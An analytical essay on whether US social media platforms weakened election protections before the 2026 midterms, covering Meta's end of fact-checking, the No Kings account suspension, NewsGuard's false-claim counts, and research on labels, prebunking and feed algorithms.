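Joel Kaplan, then Meta's head of global affairs, defended the company's policy changes on free-expression grounds in its January 2025 announcement, *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. Meta had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. Even at one million removals a day, that would mean 100,000 to 200,000 mistaken removals daily. Most of the people affected depended on Meta's appeals process.

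The argument against removing claims is strongest when nobody can yet establish whether they are true. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, while American intelligence agencies were investigating whether the virus had come from a laboratory. Removing such a claim prevents people from answering it in public as well as from making it. If a company does this during a campaign and learns after the vote that it was wrong, it can't undo any effect on the result.

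People who worry that platforms remove too many posts are right that moderation can itself interfere with an election. But that is a reason to delete fewer posts, and Meta's fact-checkers never deleted any. Meta could have stopped demoting posts that fact-checkers rated false and still labeled them with the fact-checkers' explanations. That would have answered the objection to censorship and left voters better informed.

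Kaplan also argued that fact-checkers' biases affected what they chose to check. This concern is reasonable, because a fact-checker who examines ten Republican claims for every Democratic one can leave a misleading impression even if every rating is correct. But Kaplan's announcement included no audit of American ratings to support the charge. Zuckerberg had described the programme to Congress as "industry-leading" in March 2021, and Meta still pays fact-checkers in other countries. Bias may have been worse in the United States, as Zuckerberg suggested, but Meta hasn't shown that it was.

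Unequal penalties alone wouldn't prove political bias. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh et al., 2024) found that Twitter suspended users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in 2020 much more often than users who had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans judged the sites' quality. The study covers suspensions on Twitter, not fact-checks on Facebook, but it shows that a politically neutral rule can penalise one side more.

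Indicator found that notes missed nearly all the Instagram posts that one professional agency had fact-checked, though Meta's claim that notes reach more posts may still be true. The notes system protects Meta from accusations of partisanship partly by leaving the most disputed claims uncorrected.

The claim that core voting rules remain is accurate, but those rules protect voters only if someone finds the posts that break them. In January 2025 Meta said its automated scans would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that it would generally wait for user reports before acting on lesser ones. Kaplan's examples of severe violations were terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. He didn't mention false voting instructions. Meta's midterm plan promised to remove violating posts "when we become aware of" them, so a post giving the wrong closing time for polls could stay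 up until somebody reported it.

### What Meta's error figures measure

In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. For late 2025, it reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram worldwide.

The 0.1% figure alone doesn't show an improvement. According to Kaplan's announcement, removals before the change made up less than 1% of daily content, and 10% to 20% of them may have been mistakes, so wrongful removals were already below 0.2% of all content, and perhaps below 0.1%. The reported halving is better evidence because it compares two periods, but it covers only the first months of the new approach.

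Neither figure includes the violations that Meta missed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules, and Meta starts removing posts only when its software rates a violation as very likely.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 100 | 50 |
| Violating posts removed | 85 | 48 |
| Lawful posts removed by mistake | 15 | 2 |
| Violating posts missed | 15 | 52 |
| Mistaken removals as a share of all posts | 0.15% | 0.02% |

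In this invented example, Meta could truthfully report that mistakes had fallen by 87%, even though the number of missed violations had more than tripled. Zuckerberg acknowledged the same trade-off in January 2025, when he said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

Meta's best measure of the rule-breaking content it misses is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to such material. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 0.09% in the next quarter, while enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half. It later reached 0.19–0.20%, then dropped to 0.15–0.16% by late 2025. Meta credited the drop to changes in its detection technology, but prevalence was still roughly double its level a year earlier.

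Lighter enforcement may not have caused the whole increase. Meta blamed part of the early rise on people sharing more violating material, and changes in how it labels samples can also change the figures. The figures don't cover false claims about voting. To show that it had cut mistakes without exposing voters to more falsehoods, Meta would need to publish both the prevalence of false voting instructions and the share of removals that were wrong.

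### Money, politics and the courts

The companies changed their protections over several years, and one motive is unlikely to explain every decision.

| Change | Company's stated reason | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter stopped acting on false claims about 2020 (March 2021, though it disclosed this only in January 2022) | The policy was meant for the duration of an election | Neither Musk's takeover nor Republican control of the House, since both came later |
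| X and Meta cut election staff (2022 and 2023) | Heavy losses at X; company-wide savings at Meta | Musk's opposition to the old moderation system |
| YouTube allowed false claims about 2020 (June 2023) | Removals could limit political speech without doing much to prevent harm | Republican investigations, which had begun that winter |
| Meta ended US fact-checking (January 2025) | Bias and too many mistakes | Trump's return to power |

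Cost is a good explanation for the staff cuts but a poor one for the end of fact-checking. Musk said in November 2022 that Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. Meta was laying off thousands of people across the company. But Meta once put its total spending on fact-checking since 2016 at more than $100 million, and $100 million is about 0.06% of its revenue for 2024 alone.

The evidence for political pressure is strong but circumstantial. After Republicans won the House, the Judiciary Committee under Jim Jordan subpoenaed Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet and other firms in February 2023 for records of their contacts with the government. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, and that he regretted not resisting more openly. YouTube announced in a 2025 letter to Jordan's committee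 that banned creators could return.

Trump had also made threats, writing in a 2024 book that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he did anything illegal in that year's election. When reporters asked on the day of Meta's January 2025 announcement whether Zuckerberg was responding to such threats, Trump said, "Probably."

Meta has also spent money in ways that pleased Trump. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) lists $1 million for his inauguration, $5 million for a White House ballroom and $25 million to settle his lawsuit over his suspension from Facebook. Zuckerberg put Dana White, a Trump ally who runs the fighting league UFC, on Meta's board. These moves show Meta working hard to improve relations with a president who had attacked its moderation, though they don't prove that it traded fact-checking for favourable treatment.

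In October 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said the Justice Department had asked Meta to take down a Facebook page that tracked immigration agents in Chicago. Legum reports that Meta complied, which is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's regret about yielding to officials. Meta may have had a valid safety reason, but if pressure from Biden officials threatened free expression, a request from Trump's Justice Department deserved the same suspicion.

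The courts gave the companies little reason to drop their own rules. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana ordered many agencies to stop pressing platforms to remove lawful posts, and some officials stopped sharing tips while appeals continued. The Supreme Court threw out the order in *Murthy v. Missouri* in June 2024 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was likely to cause them future harm. Days later, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a majority of the justices wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to show in its main feed. The litigation can explain why officials and companies spoke to each other less, but it didn't force any platform to allow false claims about elections.

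The Trump administration made the same free-speech argument against the government's own election work. It alleged that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had infringed the First Amendment rights of Trump and his supporters, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Warns of CISA Election Security Cuts Ahead of Midterms*. Senator Mark Warner said the White House's 2027 budget would eliminate the agency's remaining election security staff and its support for states.

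The owner's views matter most at X. Musk bought Twitter promising to loosen its moderation, then removed most of the people who moderated it. Legum reports that Musk has given more than $300 million to groups supporting Republicans in the 2026 midterms, more than any other donor. The donations came years after the cuts, so they don't explain them, but they give Musk a stake in elections while he controls X's rules for election content.

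The evidence is thinner at TikTok. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX became the leading shareholders in its American business in January 2026, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, is close to Trump. The new joint venture controls moderation for American users. Legum criticises TikTok for permanently banning the distributor of *Musk*, a critical documentary, from advertising the film. TikTok's rules forbid ads about current public officials, and Elon Musk is not one. TikTok seems to have applied the rule too broadly, but that isn't evidence that the new owners weakened protections for voters. Its ban on political ads dates from 2019, before the joint venture.

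Kaplan was a deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House before he joined Facebook, and he became its head of global affairs days before the January 2025 announcement. His promotion suggests that Meta wanted someone Republicans trusted, but Zuckerberg presented the new policy himself and had the final say. Kaplan left in October 2026, too late for his departure to change the protections voters had at the midterms.

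### The suspension of the No Kings account

On 17 October 2026, No Kings held thousands of protests against Trump, with a focus on early voting. DeFrank (2026) reported that day in *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests* that Meta appeared to have taken down the coalition's main Instagram account. The account went offline at about 1.30 p.m. Eastern time and came back about 90 minutes later, according to Legum, but the organisers couldn't post to their largest online audience again until after 5 p.m. Common Cause, which campaigns for voting rights, called the outage "an alarming act of corporate censorship".

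Just after 6 p.m., Meta spokesperson Andy Stone apologised and blamed an automated system that reacts when accounts post, share or comment very often. No Kings replied that it had posted only a handful of times, along with livestreams, in the previous 24 hours. Stone then gave a different explanation, writing that Meta's security systems had detected a tool based on the chatbot Claude that was reading profiles, posts and hashtags in sudden bursts, at about four times the earlier volume.

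The second explanation fits the organisers' reply better, because a tool can read thousands of pages without posting anything. It also means that Meta's first statement was wrong or seriously incomplete. When Legum asked whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted Meta about No Kings, the company pointed to Stone's second explanation instead of answering. The question remains open, but nobody has produced evidence of such contact.

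Legum presents the suspension as one of a series of errors that affected Trump's critics. Two days earlier, a Brazilian court had ordered Meta to stop limiting the reach of President Lula's accounts. Meta attributed the reduced reach to "unrelated global technical glitches". In September, Instagram had suspended Albanian groups that were protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Meta said those suspensions were also a mistake.

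The series justifies an investigation, but it can't establish political bias because it leaves out mistakes that affected Trump's supporters. A company that removes content on Meta's scale will accidentally remove some posts by opponents of any government. Meta could test for bias by publishing its error rates for prominent political accounts of different parties.

The Oversight Board responded to the controversy with a statement on protecting election integrity on Meta's platforms. McSherry (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, counts the Board among the suspension's critics. The Board can bind Meta only when it decides cases about particular posts or accounts, so a public statement puts pressure on the company without forcing it to act. Before the protests, the Board had agreed to review for the first time how Meta disables accounts.

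McSherry's criticism carries particular weight because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has long warned against excessive removals. She argues that services this large cannot moderate perfectly, but that powerful platforms must still get reasonably close, especially when people depend on them to take part in politics. She describes perfect moderation as balanced, targeted, transparent, swift and open to quick appeal.

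Meta's handling of No Kings did poorly on most of those tests. Meta restored the account within two hours, but the organisers couldn't post for about two more. Stone's conflicting explanations weren't transparent. The response wasn't well targeted either, since Meta could have tried blocking the suspicious tool while leaving the account online. Requiring staff to check a list of candidates' accounts before any suspension wouldn't have helped, because No Kings wasn't running for office. Meta would have needed a wider list that included groups across the political spectrum that organise voters.

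The case also weakens Meta's claim that lighter moderation protects speech. Meta had dropped fact-checking and loosened its speech rules, yet its software still silenced a large political group when the group most needed to be heard. Reducing wrongful suspensions requires better software and people who can quickly reverse mistakes, and leaving more false posts up provides neither.

### When the government is the threat

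In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Why Social Media Platforms Should Adopt a 'Militant Democracy' Framework*, Kreiss and his colleague Lorcan Neill argue that governments can't be trusted to regulate the platforms in countries where leaders are dismantling democracy. They count the United States among those countries. If such a leader controls the regulator, Kreiss argues, expanding its powers over social media is like "giving the car keys to the drunk". Most proposals for better election protections assume that the government can be trusted with this role.

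Kreiss and Neill borrow from "militant democracy", an idea the political scientist Karl Loewenstein developed in the late 1930s as fascists used elections and free speech to gain power. Its supporters hold that a democracy may restrict people who would use its freedoms to abolish them. Governments have applied the idea by banning political parties, symbols or assemblies. Kreiss and Neill want platforms to base their own content policies on democratic principles, so that the policies don't depend on a government that may itself threaten democracy.

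The proposal would matter most for powerful politicians. Suppose a president posts that officials should ignore a state's legally cast postal ballots. Platforms usually make an exception for newsworthy posts, so they may leave this one up because the president wrote it. By the reasoning of militant democracy, a platform has reason to treat the post more strictly, because the president has the power to act on the threat.

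One objection to letting platforms decide which leaders threaten democracy is that it gives enormous power to unelected executives, and half the country may see their decision as an attack on its own candidate. A platform could reduce this risk by publishing narrow rules before the campaign, such as a ban on urging officials to discard lawful votes, and applying them to every party. Enforcing these rules would still require judgement, but far less than deciding whether a politician supports democracy in general.

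A harder problem is motive, because militant democracy would require the most from platforms when resisting the government would be riskiest for them. Hendrix asked what trust and safety staff can do when the interests of a platform's owner have merged with those of an autocratic leader. Kreiss told KQED that the companies have an interest in protecting the institutions that made them profitable. That may be true over decades, but a chief executive who faces a hostile president next month has a more immediate interest in avoiding a fight.

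## What happened in the 2026 campaign and what the protections could have changed

False claims about the midterms turned up on a dozen platforms before 3 November, most often on X. No public evidence shows that these claims changed who won a seat. If the platforms had kept the protections they dropped, fewer people would probably have seen or believed some of them. But experiments on labels and feeds mostly suggest modest effects, and some of the false claims never passed through a social media platform.

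### What NewsGuard counted

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tracked false claims about the midterms and where they appeared. By 26 October it had confirmed 432 appearances of 32 claims, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Fourteen of the claims alleged fraud. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) gives the figures for a week earlier.

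| | 19 October | 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed appearances | 382 | 432 |
| Separate false claims | 27 | 32 |
| Share of appearances on X | 55% | 57% |
| Claims that NewsGuard traced to a first post on X | 14 | 17 |

These numbers imply that about 36 of the 50 appearances NewsGuard added that week were on X.

The tracker is good evidence that X was a major source of election falsehoods, since more than half of the claims started there. It is weaker evidence of X's share of the problem. NewsGuard counted appearances, so a post seen by 12 people counts as much as one seen by 12 million. Public posts on X are also easier to search than closed Facebook groups or speech in TikTok videos. Some of the claims also spread outside social media, since the tracker listed 64 websites and 24 segments on national cable news.

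NewsGuard also checked whether Community Notes had corrected false claims on X. EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026) reported that NewsGuard found notes on 13 posts and said 93.1% of the false claims had none. If the percentage refers to posts, the sample was about 188. Musk had shared at least four of the false claims that had no note.

X has introduced AI note writers since the 2024 election and now shows far more notes each day, but most of the false claims in NewsGuard's sample still had no correction. Notes may still cover election falsehoods better than they did in 2024, but NewsGuard's results can't be compared directly with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2024 results because the two groups chose posts differently.

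Just before the vote, Will Oremus similarly wrote in The Atlantic that Community Notes was "stubbornly incapable of addressing most election-related falsehoods", in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026). He also described a "liberal exodus" from X. That could make agreement on notes even harder to reach, because X may now have fewer liberal raters.

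### Four claims and their corrections

On election day, a programming error stopped scanners in Westchester County, north of New York City, from accepting paper ballots when the polls opened, so voters had to put their completed ballots in bags for officials to process later. AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) found posts that presented the fault as a Democratic plot. One suggested that someone had encouraged early voting and then blocked voting on election day, when more Republicans turn out. Another said the state attorney general's promise to monitor the situation "probably means they're cheating".

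Republicans had reason to believe the correction, which came the same day from Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman whose seat was at stake. He told a news conference that there were "no shenanigans", and he and his Democratic opponent, Cait Conley, both urged people to vote anyway. But a judge had allowed officials to move thousands of ballots to a secure warehouse, and officials expected the count to be delayed until at least Wednesday, which gave the rumour more time to spread.

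The old protections were poorly suited to these posts. The machines had failed, so a platform that removed every post about them would have removed accurate warnings. A fact-checker might also have declined to rate a post that said "probably". Under its 2020 rules, Twitter could have labeled both posts and shown them to fewer people, while X's 2026 rules left them to Community Notes unless staff escalated them. The most useful response would have been a notice telling Westchester users that they could still vote and what to do with their ballots. To send that notice, a platform would need an election team that could contact the county within an hour.

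In Sevier County, Tennessee, people claimed before election day that touchscreen machines were switching votes. The county's head of elections said tests had found no equipment errors and blamed sensitive screens. The activist group 50501 Vets Election Watch rated the claim "likely false" in its *Rumor Control* log at 9.30 a.m. on 2 November, and noted that complaints had stopped after the county gave voters styluses. The story closely resembles the Kentucky video of 2024. In such cases, a voter may honestly describe what happened on the screen and be wrong only about the cause. A label that explains the cause is fairer to that voter than removing the post, and more useful to everyone else.

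A third claim, made after the vote, was that Democrats had "materialized" 20 million new votes. People based it on a bar chart that compared the 2022 House vote with projections for 2026. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported on 9 November that nobody had confirmed the 20 million figure and that real voters had produced the result. Even a jump of that size would not prove fraud, since the Democratic House vote rose by about 25 million between the 2014 and 2018 midterms.

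Lead Stories used to be one of Meta's American fact-checking partners, and one rating from it could have led Meta to label and demote copies of the chart across Facebook. In 2026, a Lead Stories article had no automatic effect on Facebook posts in the United States. Of the four claims, this is the one where the lost protection would most clearly have changed what users saw. The label would still have come six days after the vote, too late to help anyone vote but early enough to affect whether people accepted the result.

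The fourth claim spread by text message, so no rule at Meta, X, YouTube or TikTok could have stopped the texts. Officials in Fulton County, Georgia, said some voters had received false texts about changes to their polling places, AP reported. Election watchdogs could not tell who had sent them or whether the sender meant to deceive anyone. This was potentially the most harmful of the four claims because it could send voters to the wrong building. The platforms could only have helped by showing voters the correct address, which Facebook's links to official voting information still did for people who looked.

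Disputes about the result continued for weeks. Two Senate races, in Alaska and Mississippi, were still undecided on 6 November, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a review by FactCheck.org. Donald Trump alleged fraud after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Crosscheck's *Trump’s 2026 Midterm Fraud Claims Are Contradicted by Courts and Auditors* (2026) reported that courts and auditors had found no irregularities by 4 December.

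Audits can settle such claims, but they take too long to help a moderator on election night. A platform can still add a label telling readers that votes are still being counted, as Facebook and Twitter did in 2020. The platform doesn't have to judge whether fraud occurred to add that label, so the free-speech argument against it is weak.

### The case that it mattered little

A week before the vote, Newton published a column titled "The AI election that wasn't", explaining that voters had other things on their minds, at least for now. Sceptics could also point to a recent failed prediction. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says that 2024 "was supposed to be" the first AI election.

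Data on how people used AI partly support the sceptics. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises a meeting of researchers held days before the midterms and cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbots and Google's AI summaries answered practical questions, such as when and where to vote, correctly about 92% to 95% of the time, though they did worse in Spanish. An error rate of 5% to 8% is still high for questions about polling places.

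The 8% figure also leaves out people who saw AI-generated election information without asking a chatbot. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation, about 40% of voters had already received election details through an AI search summary, Xinhua reported.

Many of the campaign's misleading messages did not depend on AI or social media. FactCheck.org found that Democratic-aligned groups misleadingly accused Republicans of voting against the release of files on Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender, and that Republicans distorted their opponents' positions on transgender children. More than 350 television ads mentioned Epstein after Labor Day. Restoring all of the election protections would not have affected these ads, because the protections were never meant to stop candidates from distorting each other's records.

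The first assessments after the vote were also sceptical that AI ads had swayed voters. In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026), experts said the real harm may have been deeper divisions and a loss of trust. Javaid reported for NPR in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents imitated most often with AI, won his Senate race in Texas.

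Talarico was one of the main targets of the fake videos, and he won in a state that usually elects Republicans. That would be surprising if the videos were as powerful as some people feared. They may still have reduced his margin. Republican-affiliated groups paid for most of the AI ads, and the national swing against their party could have hidden a small effect.

The sceptics' evidence is mainly about who won, but election protections were never only meant to protect the result. If 200 people lose their vote because of a false post, that is serious harm even in a race won by 20,000 votes. So is a rumour that leads to death threats against an election worker. A post-election review that examines only whether AI swayed the result will miss both kinds of harm.

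### What labels and advance warnings do

There is strong evidence that warning labels work on people who see them. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Everyone judged true and false news posts, and a randomly chosen group saw warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

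The result for distrustful people weakens one defence of Meta's decision, which is that many conservatives thought the fact-checkers were biased. Even if they did, the labels probably still helped some of them avoid being fooled.

These experiments probably overstate what labels did on Facebook, because participants were paying attention and most of the false posts they saw had a label. If labelled posts received only 10% of the views of election falsehoods, labels that reduced belief by 27.6% would reduce it by less than 3% overall. The labels Meta dropped worked well on the posts that had them, but too few posts did.

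A study in *Nature Communications* followed 237,180 fact-checked posts on X from October 2022 to June 2024, EconoTimes reported. Displaying a Community Note reduced a post's later spread by 61.2% on average, but total engagement across the system fell by only an estimated 14.9%. Late notes could explain most of that gap. A 61.2% cut in later spread produces a 14.9% cut in the total if only about a quarter of the spread is still to come when notes appear.

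By a rough calculation, notes would have cut engagement with NewsGuard's whole sample by about 1%, assuming that they reduced total engagement by 14.9% on each of the 7% of posts that had one and that all the posts were equally popular. If every post had received a note, no faster than usual, the cut would have been about 15%. Both numbers are probably too high, because the study found smaller effects on political posts and on posts from prominent accounts.

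Advance warnings avoid the problem of delay because they reach people before the rumour does. They suit elections because election misinformation often follows the same pattern every cycle. *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* (Brouard and Harper, October 2026) listed false claims that voters were likely to see, based on this pattern. Twitter had tried advance warnings in October 2020, when it put notices in American users' feeds warning of false claims about postal voting.

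*Prebunking elections rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) tested warnings written with the help of AI on 4,293 registered voters. The warnings reduced belief in specific election myths among both Democrats and Republicans for at least a week. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty, Gehrke and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments in the United States and Brazil. People's confidence in elections increased when they were given facts about election security in advance, and also when they were shown statements from politicians who vouched for a result against their own side's interest, much as Lawler did when he rejected the rumour about the Westchester machines.

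Advance warnings are therefore a promising protection for a platform that worries about censorship, since they don't remove or demote anyone's post. They work best on predictable rumours, though. In October a platform could have warned voters that voting machines sometimes break down and that officials can still count the ballots, but nobody could have warned them about Westchester.

### What changes to the feed do

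During the 2020 campaign, academics worked with Meta on the largest experiments on election feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and knowledge barely changed. In a companion experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Those users saw less news from untrustworthy sources but also knew less about the news, and their political attitudes stayed much the same.

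In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues (2024) tested a more drastic change and found similar results. They paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote and compared them with people who left for only one week. The effects on turnout and on belief in the election's legitimacy were close to zero. If leaving Facebook altogether has so little effect, demoting some false posts seems unlikely to change many people's trust in elections within a few weeks.

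Critics later found that Facebook had switched on its emergency "break the glass" measures during the feed experiment, which seriously complicated the results. Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures reduced the misinformation seen by users with the ordinary feed by roughly a quarter. The comparison between the two groups was still fair because the researchers had assigned people at random. But readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking keeps misinformation down, when the researchers had partly tested an emergency version.

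The criticism matters more to the 2026 charge than the original finding does, because it is some of the best evidence that a company can quickly reduce the misinformation people see when it decides to. In its plan for the midterms, Meta made no public commitment to do so again.

Newer experiments on X found somewhat larger effects. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). Volunteers who saw fewer hostile posts about the other party for ten days felt about two points warmer towards it on a 100-point scale. The researchers didn't need X's permission, which makes the method valuable now that companies share less data.

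*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on some current issues. People who switched away from it did not move back, apparently because they kept following the activist accounts it had shown them. This may explain why the 2020 experiments, which took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years, found so little. It also suggests that a platform can't undo the effects of years of recommendations by changing its feed in the month before the election.

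None of these feed experiments tested false voting instructions, the posts that can do the most direct harm. Political views form over many years, but someone who believes a false poll closing time for one afternoon can miss the chance to vote. Small effects on attitudes are therefore a poor reason to neglect rules on posts about voting procedures.

### Why more false claims would not prove the charge

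If voters saw more false claims in 2026 than in 2022, the reduced protections may not have been the cause. Several other things changed over those four years, and each could have caused an increase by itself.

Politicians supplied more of the material. Trump and his allies spent the last weeks of the campaign encouraging a "relentless stream of doubt" about the election, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Allies Flood Zone with Election Doubt* (2026). Trump also offered $1 million for voter fraud tips that led to a conviction, which gave people a reason to look for suspicious incidents and post them. Most of the old protections were weakest against politicians, whose statements Meta's fact-checkers did not rate.

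AI made deception easier. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents, told Xinhua that a propagandist can now keep changing a post slightly until a version gets past moderation. Deck reported that spending on AI-made political ads was more than 3,000 times higher than in the 2024 cycle. Even a platform that had kept its full 2020 staff would have faced more fakes in 2026 than in 2020, and more convincing ones.

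Federal help also declined. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between the government, the states and the companies before the midterms.

Researchers also counted differently in 2020 and 2026, so the higher 2020 figure does not mean that year was worse. *The Long Fuse* logged 639 incidents in 2020, all reported by its research coalition's analysts or partners, and a single incident could cover many posts. NewsGuard, which searches for places where claims it has debunked appear, had found 432 appearances by late October 2026. Researchers have also lost CrowdTangle and free access to X's data since 2020, so they may find fewer falsehoods even if more are circulating.

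These changes can hide the effect of the platforms' cuts as easily as exaggerate it, so a drop in the false claims that researchers find would not show that the cuts were harmless.

### A comparison that would isolate the platforms' part

Meta could run the best test itself. Fact-checkers would rate posts as before, and Meta would randomly choose which of the false ones to label and demote. The difference in later views between the two groups would measure the protection's effect, because AI, politicians and federal policy would affect both groups equally. Meta should exclude false voting instructions, since it would be wrong to leave those up for research.

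Randomly choosing which posts get the protection would show how it affects their spread but not how it affects voters. To measure the effect on voters, Meta could restore fact-checking in some randomly chosen areas and survey people both there and elsewhere about common rumours. It would need to choose whole areas instead of individual users because friends share posts with each other. The areas would also have to be large, since many posts cross county and state lines.

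Outside researchers could try a weaker version without Meta's help. Meta ended fact-checking in the United States in 2025 but kept it in Canada, where people see many of the same English-language posts. The researchers could take false claims that circulated in both countries, on subjects that interest both audiences, such as vaccines, and compare how far they spread in each country before and after the change.

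| Average views per false claim | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,000,000 | 1,800,000 | 1.8 times |
| Canada | 100,000 | 130,000 | 1.3 times |

The Canadian figure is an estimate of how much American views would have grown anyway, for instance because of better AI tools. Dividing 1.8 by 1.3 gives about 1.4, so the end of fact-checking would account for an increase of roughly 40% in American views, not the 80% that a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

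The method assumes that nothing else changed in only one of the two countries, which is hard to defend in an American election year. Too few Canadians see claims about Georgia's voting machines to allow a comparison, so researchers would also have to assume that fact-checking affects election rumours the same way it affects other claims.

A comparison between platforms would help with that, because it could use the election claims themselves. TikTok kept its fact-checkers while Meta dropped them, so researchers could check whether the reach of the same election falsehoods grew more on Facebook than on TikTok between 2024 and 2026. TikTok's change of ownership complicates this test, but if its results agreed with those of the Canadian one, the case against Meta's decision would be much stronger. Both tests need view counts for individual posts, and the Canadian one needs them split by country.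 The companies hold the most complete records.
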